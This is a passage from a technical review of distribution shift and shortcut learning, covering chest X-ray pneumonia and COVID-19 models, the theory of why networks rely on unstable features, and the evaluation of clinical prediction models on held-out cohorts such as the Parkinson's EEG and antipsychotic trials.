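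They also tested a remedy. They wrote each record as text, converted the text to a list of numbers with a language model, and trained a small network on those numbers. They then adjusted the network with 32 labelled target records and used another 32 to choose settings. In the 500 pairs with the largest changes in relation, the adjustment improved predictions of public insurance by 5.4 points on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The average gain over all 2,550 pairs was 1.2 points. This difference is consistent with target labels mattering most when the relation has changed.

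*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a broader study from the same research group. Its 2025 revision covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds that changes in the relation are the most common kind of shift. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share authors, rely heavily on the same census surveys and use the same decomposition.

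*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) found a different pattern when it tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting sepsis, hospital readmission and loan repayment. The loss of accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with the change in the distribution of labels, but had no clear relationship with the paper's measure of concept shift.

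The disagreement is partly about terminology, since what Gardner and colleagues measure as a change in labels can appear in the decomposition as a changed relation between inputs and label. It also depends on how they divided the data. In the loan task, they split borrowers by an outside estimate of credit risk, so the training and target groups are almost certain to repay at different rates.

The choice of metric also matters, because a change in prevalence alone affects accuracy but not AUROC. In TableShift, a strong tree-based model lost 22.6 points of accuracy on the loan task and 5.1 points on predicting lead in children's blood, where the populations differ in household poverty. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROC on both tasks with newer models and found a larger loss on the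 lead task than on the loan task.

Those newer models are networks pretrained on many tables. They predict the labels in a new table from a set of labelled rows, without further training. Loza and colleagues tested nine of them on up to three tasks and reported that AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The type of shift mattered more than whether the pretraining tables were real or synthetic. We can't rely on more pretraining to fix a changed relation, because two people with identical rows still get the same prediction when the variable that distinguishes them is missing.

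### Why tables and images differ

Liu and colleagues also use missing variables to explain why changed relations are so common in tables. A row of census data leaves out most of what determines a person's income, such as the local economy and the cost of living, and these differ between places. In an image dataset, the label usually comes from a person looking at the image, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label, and a photograph of a dog shows a dog wherever it was taken.

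The digit images from earlier sections fit this account. Maia Polo and colleagues used MNIST as the training population and replaced up to half of the target's images with ones from USPS. DetectShift found a change in the inputs but none in their relation to the label, though each test set had only about 310 images, so the test could have missed a small change. Reweighting improved the predictions. When they applied the same tests to data on Brazilian students' family backgrounds and maths scores, the relation between background and score in 2018, 2019 and 2020 differed from the one in 2017.

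The contrast is less sharp in medicine, where the label for an image often comes from a biopsy or from what later happens to the patient. A mammogram doesn't show everything that determines whether a mass is malignant, so the same appearance can carry different risks at different hospitals. Even when doctors label the images by eye, two hospitals may use different criteria. A team should ask how its labels were assigned before assuming that an imaging model faces only covariate shift.

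## Find the features that will not hold

When an input's relation to the label changes, a model's performance suffers only to the extent that the model relies on that input. Training determines how much the model relies on each input, and this stays the same wherever the model is used later.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on a portable machine that leaves a visible marker on each image. Among patients whose lungs look the same, those with the marker have nine times the odds of pneumonia, and a model trained there learns this. If a patient's lungs suggest a 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9), the marker raises the model's estimate to 50%. At a second hospital, which uses portable machines for everyone, the right answer is 10%, but the model still gives 50%. At a third, which reserves them for its healthiest patients, those with the marker might have one-ninth the odds, so the right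 answer would be about 1%, but the model would still give 50%.

The marker is an unstable feature, and researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. Using one can improve a model's training accuracy, as in Colored MNIST, where shape alone gives the right label only 75% of the time. But models also rely on unstable features when a stable one would give the right answer every time.

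### Two reasons training uses a feature it doesn't need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, explain this with linear classifiers. Suppose each patient has a stable finding *s*, which is positive in sick patients and negative in healthy ones, and a marker *m*, which is +1 or −1. The classifier predicts "sick" if the score *a*·*s* + *b*·*m* is positive. The marker agrees with the label in most training cases (the majority) and disagrees in the rest (the minority).

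In the simplest data, s is exactly +1 or −1. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights (the lowest a² + b²) that give every training case a score of at least 1 in the right direction. This requires a + b ≥ 1 for the majority and a − b ≥ 1 for the minority. The smallest solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the classifier ignores the marker, even if the minority is only 1% of the data.

Real data also contain hard cases, and a larger group tends to contain more of them. Suppose the weakest finding is 0.2 in the majority and 1 in the minority. The conditions are now 0.2a + b ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1. Without the marker, a would have to be 5, for a total of 25. The smallest solution is a = 5/3 and b = 2/3, for a total of about 3.2. If the marker reverses for a patient with a finding of 0.2, the score is 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the model misclassifies a patient whom the finding alone would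 have classified correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority from stable features alone, divided by the size needed to classify everyone that way. They prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 1/5, so b must be between 0.11 and 4. As the minority shrinks, r approaches zero and the lower limit approaches 1. Reversing the marker changes a score by 2b, so when b is near 1, a score of 1 can turn negative. The theory assumes that the required weights grow with the number of training cases, and they did in experiments on two image datasets.

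The other reason, a statistical skew, applies even when the maximum-margin classifier gives the marker no weight, because gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly. Suppose the marker agrees with the label in 90% of cases in the simplest data. At the start of training, all cases contribute equally to the gradient, so b grows by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every 1 that a grows. With an exponential loss, b then levels off at ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.1, while a keeps growing roughly as ln(0.6t), where t is the training time. The ratio b/a is about 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000, so training a thousand times longer only roughly halves it.

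To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with an added feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that conflicted with it. They duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. The duplicates added no harder cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but the networks relied more on the added feature. Repeat images from one hospital in a pooled dataset could have the same effect.

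The proofs rest on five assumptions about the data. The stable features determine the label perfectly, and their distribution is the same in every population. Among examples with the same label, the unstable feature is independent of the stable ones. The unstable feature takes only two values in training, and the classifier receives it as a separate input. Hospital data usually violate most of these assumptions, and each violation allows another way for training to fail.

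### A shortcut that is simpler than the signal

Both skews arise even when the stable feature is as easy to use as the shortcut. If the stable feature is harder to use, the model also starts learning the shortcut first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for a label that depends on two yes-or-no findings. A patient is sick if exactly one of them is present (the "exclusive or", or XOR), so neither finding alone helps predict the label. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most cases, and all the other inputs are noise.

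The analysis covers a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of new cases. With d inputs, the shortcut initially affects the weight updates roughly √d times as strongly as the XOR signal, so the network soon predicts from the shortcut alone. Once it classifies the majority confidently, those cases produce almost no gradient, and little gradient remains for learning the real rule. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens with about as many training cases as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

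The final result requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as d grows. When the share is constant, the network still learns the shortcut first, but in simulations it could learn the XOR rule later. Some neurons then encoded the rule while others still encoded the shortcut.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that training on small batches favours the correct feature, while training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut. But they assume that separate parts of the network already represent the two features, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights. Smaller batches did reduce reliance on colour in Li et al.'s Colored MNIST experiments, but a team shouldn't count on batch size to remove a shortcut.

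### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The best-known medical case is from 2018. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained networks on NIH, on Mount Sinai and on both, and measured AUROC on new patients:

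| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's 0.931 is misleading, because at each hospital the model did no better than the model trained there. The high figure comes from comparing patients across hospitals. A rule that ignores the image and scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches 0.861.

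A network could easily learn such a rule. Another network, trained to identify the source of an image, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 could each identify the hospital on their own with at least 95% certainty.

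Using an image's source hospital as a predictor is valid on any mixture of the two training hospitals, because disease prevalence among Mount Sinai's images stays the same however the two are weighted. Indiana's data is not a mixture of the two, so the rule has no basis there.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't prove that the rule did harm, since the pooled model scored higher there than either of the others. A second experiment is more convincing. Zech and colleagues drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided:

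| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted its label, the better the model performed on the training hospitals and the worse it performed in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern holds in both directions.

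Some of the natural difference in prevalence came from how the images were labelled. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used.

During the pandemic, many developers built COVID-19 detectors from data in which the positive and negative images came from entirely separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated one such dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version 2021). Its 112,120 negative images came from NIH, and its 408 positive images came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online sources. The networks did very well on held-out images from this dataset, but their performance fell by half on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

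DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region. These networks failed on the first dataset in the same way, so a shared region wasn't enough to prevent the problem. The gap remained with simpler models. It also remained when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely explanation.

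Later work found that a model's performance can drop even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period. The drop isn't enough to show that the model relied on a shortcut, because the patients and the disease may also have changed.

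### Can the model's representation identify the cohort?

A team can use four checks to look for unstable features in its own model. The first works even if the team doesn't suspect any particular feature. The team trains a simple classifier to predict each patient's cohort from the outputs of the model's last hidden layer, then tests it on new patients and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the largest cohort. This check should be run separately for sick and healthy patients. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that, if the two groups were combined, the outputs of a model that detected only real pneumonia would still help predict the hospital.

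If the classifier succeeds, the information is available to the model, but the model may not use it. Even if the classifier fails, a shortcut may still exist within the cohorts. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, because the two used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency department X-rays. A team that treated the hospital as one cohort would not have looked for this difference.

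### Do fits on separate cohorts disagree?

The next step is to fit the same simple model to each cohort and compare the coefficients. If a lab value raises the predicted risk of death at one hospital and lowers it at another, a model that relies on it will be wrong at one or both. A difference in the size of a coefficient matters too, because the coefficient may also differ in the target population.

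For a quick check, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every cohort, then subtracting the lowest from the highest. Correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2 give a range of 0.8. Small cohorts produce a range by chance. With five cohorts of 100 patients each, a feature unrelated to the label in every cohort would have an average range of about 0.23.

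A correlation can vary for harmless reasons, such as a change in prevalence. Coefficients can change sign when two inputs carry much the same information, even if the combined prediction stays the same. More seriously, a feature can be stable across every training cohort and fail only in the target population.

A feature can make a model fail on a new population even if it is uncorrelated with the label in training. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs on images that were mostly bluish, with a greenish minority. The tint was unrelated to the label, but accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test images were greenish. They trace the failure to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would have noticed by looking at the images.

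### Does editing the feature change the output?

A team can test a suspected feature by changing it and leaving the rest of the case alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive image and a negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the marker more common among positives, and fell when it received the one more common among negatives. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect, so the markers themselves mattered. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

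To find these suspect features, they used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction, and a network that redrew negative images to look positive. The network changed the lungs, as it should, but also the markers and borders.

Maps like these can be falsely reassuring. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that analysed only the lungs. Its maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, yet there were still signs of bias from the image sources. A map shows which areas of an image influence the model's output, but a difference in image processing can affect the lungs as much as the corners.

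For the same reason, no one can edit out a feature that is spread over most of the image. An edit may also create something the model has never seen, such as a black square where a marker used to be, and that alone may change the output. Gu and Shi (2025) found in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* that covering a planted patch raised some networks' accuracy, so a model can be sensitive to a feature without benefiting from it.

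### Does accuracy fall where feature and label conflict?

The most direct evidence comes from cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as sick patients without the marker and healthy patients with it. Average accuracy can hide failures on these cases. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained an ordinary network on the Waterbirds images, in which most birds appear against their usual background. The network was 88.8% accurate on average but 32.2% on the worst combination of bird and background.

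Li, Gai and Zhang turn this idea into a score called shortcut bias, which is based on pairs of cases. Some pairs differ in the suspected feature but not in the correct one, so their labels match. Others differ only in the correct feature, so their labels differ. A model that follows the suspected feature alone gives different answers when the labels match and the same answer when they differ. It scores 1, and a model that always follows the correct feature scores 0.

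This check would not have worked on the first COVID-19 dataset, which contained no positive images from NIH and no negative ones from the online collection. Where conflicting cases do exist, they may be rare, or harder for other reasons. For example, a collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube, and patients without a tube may have a smaller collapse that is harder to see. Comparing the model with one whose input excludes the tube would help show whether it does worse on these patients because it relies on the tube or because their cases are harder.

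Good results at a new hospital don't rule out a shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so a model that detects the tube might pass an outside test and then miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. In the COVID-19 study, patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may also have come from shortcuts.

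### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If a single layer were responsible for a shortcut, a team could inspect or retrain that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether this is the case in four kinds of image network. In one experiment, they added a clearly visible digit to the corner of nearly every training image to indicate its class. On test images where the digit was unrelated to the class, error rose from 1.9% to 11.6% for the least affected network and from 7.2% to 52.4% for the most affected.

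They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on the altered data and the others on clean data. No single block accounted for the whole effect. The earlier blocks mostly made the shortcut available, and the last layer did the most to reduce the networks' use of correct features. When the last layer was trained on clean data and all the earlier layers on altered data, the networks avoided 67–88% of the extra error across three datasets, so the earlier layers had kept much of the information needed for a correct answer.

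Networks also learned different shortcuts in different blocks. They learned the corner digit in earlier blocks than a link between gender and hair colour, for which the second-to-last block contributed about 60%. A method that retrains particular layers may therefore work on one dataset but not another.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

Most classifiers estimate the probability of a label given the input, and can stop improving once a shortcut predicts the label well. A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs look like for each label, then picks the label under which the new input is most probable. It has to model the lungs as well as the marker, because both are part of the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, training every model from scratch:

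| Benchmark | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | New hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst region, later years | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst group | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier's advantage on CelebA nearly disappears against an ordinary classifier trained with equal numbers of examples from each class, which reached 68.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's average accuracy on familiar data was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary one.

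Measurements during training on CivilComments support this explanation. The ordinary classifier's gradients on majority cases soon fell almost to zero, while the generative classifier's did not. But in a simulation with one stable feature, one shortcut and many noisy inputs, the generative classifier did better than the ordinary one only when the stable feature was consistent. When that feature's standard deviation within each class rose from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse on both familiar and shifted data. Generative image classifiers are also very slow to use, because they must process each image many times for every possible label.

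### Vision-language models

Training on a huge variety of images doesn't remove shortcuts either. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 where a misleading feature, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, seemed to be the cause. To check the cause, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, and kept a question only if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models.

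Fifteen models, all from early 2025 or before, scored 15–38% on the original questions, where guessing would give about 41%. They scored 64–85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The selection of questions exaggerates this gap, especially for GPT-4o, but the models also scored only 23–51% on the newly generated images with the misleading feature.

Warning a model about misleading features helped somewhat. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, from 38% to 52% on the original questions. Fine-tuning the same model on generated examples helped much more, raising its accuracy from 35% to 78% on kinds of shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data. But its overall performance fell by 14%, perhaps because the same associations are often useful.

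### When removal is learnable

Zhou and colleagues study when an algorithm can separate shortcuts from stable features. In their model, each unstable feature equals the label times a number that depends on the cohort, plus noise. If each unstable feature's number is the same in every cohort, the data cannot show which features are unstable, however large the sample. The same limit applied to extrapolation beyond the hull, which works only in directions in which the cohorts differ.

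With u unstable features, u + 1 cohorts are enough to find them if the cohorts differ in sufficiently varied ways. Fewer can be enough when the shifts have a simpler structure. The sample needed from each cohort is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the cohorts differ, so halving γ quadruples the sample needed. In simulations, the method correctly identified 20% of the stable features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6.

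A wide range of correlations is therefore a sign that a feature may not hold, but it also makes the dataset more useful because the problem is visible in it. On three image benchmarks, networks trained on data where learned features typically had a wider range of correlations also had higher accuracy on the worst group.

Even when the data are sufficient to identify the stable features, finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which trying every combination of features succeeds with a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can succeed if a related problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and efficient methods can work if the stable features are few or the unstable ones vary visibly between cohorts.

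## Test on whole cohorts held out of training

A held-out cohort is a whole cohort that isn't used to train the model or to make any choice about it. Its patients come from a population absent from the training data, as they will at deployment. A random split can't reproduce this because it puts patients from every cohort in both the training and test sets.

### The protocol

With five cohorts, a team trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on each cohort once. All of a patient's records must stay on the same side of the split. The Parkinson's study mentioned earlier has about 63 short samples of brain activity per person. A random split of those samples would put nearly everyone in both the training and the test data, and the model could score well by recognising individuals.

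A team must make every choice about the model using the training cohorts alone. These choices include which inputs to use, how to fill in missing values, when to stop training and where to set the decision threshold. Suppose a team tries 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a held-out cohort of 100 patients. If the models' errors are independent, the best of them will score about 78% by luck. A team that keeps this model and reports its score has used the held-out cohort for selection, and needs another cohort for testing.

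*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces, and compares three such rules. The first picks the model that does best on held-back cases from the training cohorts. The second holds out each training cohort in turn and picks the settings that do best on average across the held-out cohorts. The third picks the model that does best on the test cohort itself, which shows what an ideal choice could achieve but is no longer a fair test. The second rule best matches the goal of finding a model that works on new populations, though each model trained during selection has less data to learn from.

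Information about the test cohort can also leak in through pretraining. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examine this risk in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* for image networks pretrained on a large collection of labelled photos, which may include pictures much like those in the test cohort.

The team should report more than a single average over the held-out cohorts. For each cohort, it should give the size, the error rates for sick and healthy people separately, the score of a rule that gives everyone the same answer and, where one exists, the score of a local model.

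It also helps to report transfer in every direction, since a model trained at hospital A may do well at hospital B even when a model trained at B does poorly at A. With D cohorts there are D(D − 1) ordered pairs. Testing a model trained on each possible set of cohorts on every cohort left out of that set takes D(2^(D−1) − 1) runs, which is 75 for five cohorts and 5,110 for ten.

### Parkinson's disease in five cohorts

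Rasmussen and colleagues carried out all 75 runs for five cohorts with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The cohorts came from New Mexico, Iowa, San Diego, Oregon and South Dakota, and together included 174 people with Parkinson's disease and 111 without it. Twenty runs used one training cohort, 30 used two, 20 used three and 5 used four.

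Within each run, they divided the training patients into five parts, measured how well each electrode alone could identify the disease, and kept the best ones. They then averaged the network's predictions over each person's samples and classified the person as a patient if the average was at least 0.5. The held-out cohort did not influence which electrodes were chosen. But the inner test used new patients from the training cohorts, so it could still favour electrodes that work only in those cohorts.

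The five runs with four training cohorts are closest to deployment, because they use all the data available. The counts below are for the four best electrodes, the setting that Rasmussen and colleagues used to choose the network's final weights, and follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report:

| Held-out cohort | Patients recognised | Controls recognised | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer |
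|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 18 of 27 | 17 of 29 | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Iowa | 80 of 81 | 6 of 41 | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| San Diego | 7 of 15 | 15 of 16 | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Oregon | 29 of 38 | 15 of 21 | 74.6% | 64.4% |
| South Dakota | 9 of 13 | 3 of 4 | 70.6% | 76.5% |

Accuracy was almost the same at Iowa and San Diego, but the models made opposite errors. The model tested at Iowa classified 115 of 122 people as patients, while the one tested at San Diego classified only 8 of 31 as patients and missed more than half of the actual patients. Neither model would be usable without at least a new threshold, and you can't tell that from accuracy alone.

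Across all five cohorts, the models classified 199 of 285 people correctly, or 69.8%. Labeling everyone a patient would have been correct for 174, or 61.1%, so the models had learned something that transfers, but not much. With every electrode included, they classified 203 people correctly, so selecting electrodes didn't improve the overall result. All the patients had an established diagnosis, so the study doesn't test whether EEG can detect the disease early.

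### Where the 94.1% comes from

The abstract gives a much better figure, an accuracy of up to 94.1% on held-out cohorts. This is the result for South Dakota, the smallest cohort, with eight electrodes and three training cohorts. An accuracy of 94.1% there is 16 people out of 17, averaged over the four possible sets of three training cohorts. (The reported standard deviation implies that the four runs got 15, 16, 16 and 17 people right.)

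Thirteen of the 17 people were patients, so a model that always answered "patient" would score 76.5%. A single result of 16 out of 17 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 71% to nearly 100%. The four runs don't narrow this range much, because they all tested the same 17 people.

The figure is also the highest of 80, from five cohorts, four sizes of training set and four choices of electrodes. When the fourth training cohort was added, accuracy at South Dakota fell to 82.4% with eight electrodes and 70.6% with four. Always answering "patient" would score higher than 70.6%, but accuracy understates the model's performance here, because the model correctly classified three of the four controls and the constant answer would get all four wrong.

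### Does distance from the hull explain the asymmetry?

Transfer in this study seems to depend strongly on direction. With all electrodes, accuracy was 87.7% when training on New Mexico and testing on South Dakota, but 60.6% in the other direction. Rasmussen and colleagues attribute such gaps to geometry, and state that the gaps are larger for populations farther from the hull of the training cohorts.

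They didn't measure that distance, and they list estimating discrepancy from finite samples as an open problem. A team can at least compare the inputs with the nearest mixture of cohorts (see "Measure where the target population lies").

The discrepancy in their bound can't explain the asymmetry between two cohorts either, because it is the same in both directions, as is the bound's other penalty, the lowest combined error that any single model can reach on both cohorts. Only the training error can differ, and an upper bound doesn't predict the actual risk. The largest density ratio does depend on direction. If one cohort contains every kind of patient found in another, but not the reverse, the ratio is moderate in one direction and infinite in the other.

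A simpler explanation is the mix of patients and controls. A rule that ignores the EEG and labels everyone a patient scores 76.5% at South Dakota and 48.2% at New Mexico. That gap is 28 points, and the gap between the models was 27. Across the five cohorts, the supposedly easy targets are also the ones where always giving the more common answer is right most often. South Dakota ranks first on both measures, followed by Iowa and Oregon, with New Mexico and San Diego close together at the end.

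The choice of training cohort affected accuracy much less than the choice of target cohort. For any given target, accuracy varied by less than 6 points between sources, while average accuracy on different targets ranged from 63% to 86%. Part of the reason may be that the figures for pairs of cohorts don't come only from models trained on a single cohort. For each target, the average of these figures equals the average over all four sizes of training set, so they seem to include every run in which the source was one of the training cohorts.

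When sources are compared on the same target with all electrodes, runs that included San Diego in training had the lowest or joint lowest accuracy at three of the other four cohorts. Rasmussen and colleagues, however, describe San Diego as a cohort whose models transfer well. San Diego looks good in a plain average over targets because that average leaves out San Diego itself, one of the two lowest-scoring targets.

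New Mexico and Iowa used the same recording system. If similar equipment made cohorts closer, and the distance between cohorts determined how well a model transferred, each should have been the best training source for the other. Including Iowa in training did give the highest accuracy at New Mexico, but including New Mexico gave no advantage at Iowa.

### Telling the cohorts apart

Rasmussen and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which cohort a sample came from. It was more than 90% accurate in most tests on new people, whereas always guessing Iowa would be right for 44% of samples. They conclude that a disease model could easily learn the peculiarities of a site. This is a good reason to test on held-out cohorts, even though the disease models may not have used those peculiarities.

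Some of the clues may come from the data processing. The network analysed 256-second windows, and shorter recordings were padded with zeros. A typical Iowa recording lasted about 149 seconds, so more than 40% of its window was padding, while a typical Oregon recording filled the window. A classifier could use the padding to help distinguish Iowa recordings from Oregon ones without any information about the brain or the electrodes.

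This result is a problem for the geometric explanation. If cohorts are this easy to tell apart, a discrepancy based on equally flexible models will be large for every held-out cohort. All five targets would then be far from the hull, and distance could explain little of why models recognised patients and controls at fairly similar rates in Oregon but hardly recognised controls in Iowa.

### More cohorts or more patients?

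Accuracy generally improved with more training cohorts. With four electrodes, the average over the five targets was 68.5% with one training cohort, 72.1% with two, 73.3% with three and 69.8% with four. The drop from three to four cohorts is mostly due to South Dakota, where each person counts for almost 6 percentage points. Without it, the average rises with each added cohort, from 64.7% to 67.6%, 68.8% and 69.7%.

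However, adding a cohort also adds people. A single training cohort had 57 people on average, and a set of four had 228. The study didn't compare training sets with the same number of people, such as 56 from Iowa against 14 from each of four cohorts. It therefore can't show whether the models improved because the training data were more diverse or because there were more of them.

Part of the gain came from a shift in errors, from misclassified controls to missed patients. Models trained on a single cohort and tested at New Mexico recognised 94% of patients but only about 22% of controls, so they labelled most controls as patients. Models trained on four cohorts recognised 67% of patients and 59% of controls. A clinic that uses the test for screening might not consider this an improvement, because the test would miss more patients.

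Rasmussen and colleagues also report that results became more stable with more training cohorts. Some of this stability comes from the study design. For a given target, any two sets of three training cohorts share at least two cohorts, while two different single cohorts have no overlap, so results from the three-cohort sets should vary less even if diversity has no benefit. With four training cohorts, there is only one run per target. The four-electrode models had their smallest spread between targets in this setting, partly because accuracy at South Dakota had fallen to the level of the other targets.

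### The argument from shrinking sets of models

Rasmussen and colleagues explain the benefit of more cohorts using the set H_d(ε) of all models whose risk on cohort d is at most ε. A model that does well on every training cohort must be in the intersection of these sets. Adding a cohort can only remove models from the intersection. A model that relies on a peculiarity of one site should fail at another and be removed, leaving models that rely on signs of disease the sites share.

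The set relation is correct, and every model in the intersection has a risk of at most ε anywhere inside the hull. But pooled training can select a model outside the intersection. Suppose a model that relies on an X-ray marker has an error rate of 5% on 95% of the data and 40% at a small hospital that supplies the rest. Its pooled error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%. Another model relies on the lungs and has an error rate of 8% everywhere. For ε = 10%, only the lung model is in the intersection, but pooled training selects the marker model because its pooled error rate is lower.

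Models that fit every training cohort can still fail on populations outside the hull of those cohorts. Adding cohorts doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in all of them. The argument doesn't predict diminishing returns, as Rasmussen and colleagues suggest, since the fifth cohort may rule out more models than the previous four. If the cohorts' outcomes are noisy or their labels conflict, there may be no model that fits every cohort.

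### What the electrode maps show

The chosen electrodes may show which features hold across cohorts. Rasmussen and colleagues mapped how often each electrode was among the best four, first in runs that trained on one cohort alone and then in all runs that included that cohort. The single-cohort maps already shared areas at the back of the head, near the front of the crown and at both temples. The maps from all runs were smoother and more alike, and increasingly resembled Iowa's. Rasmussen and colleagues interpret this as convergence on signs of Parkinson's disease that hold across populations.

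Iowa supplied 43% of the people and 44% of the samples. In a pool that includes Iowa, an electrode that works well there has a large advantage in the inner test, whether or not it works elsewhere. The mixed maps also share much of their data, because of the 15 possible training sets that contain a given cohort, 7 also contain any other given cohort. Repeating the selection with equal weight for each cohort would help show how much of the pattern is due to Iowa's size. The agreement between the single-cohort maps is better evidence, since those runs share no training patients.

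### Antipsychotic trials

Pooling cohorts can also fail to help. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict which people with schizophrenia would meet a standard definition of remission after four weeks in a trial of antipsychotic medication. They used data from 1,513 participants in five international trials, one in teenagers, one in older adults, one in adults with a first episode and two in adults with chronic illness. The model was a penalised regression with 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment.

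They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that the model predicts correctly. A model that predicts the same outcome for every patient scores 50%.

| Tested on | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used to fit the model | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
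| A different trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| The trial left out, after training on the other four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

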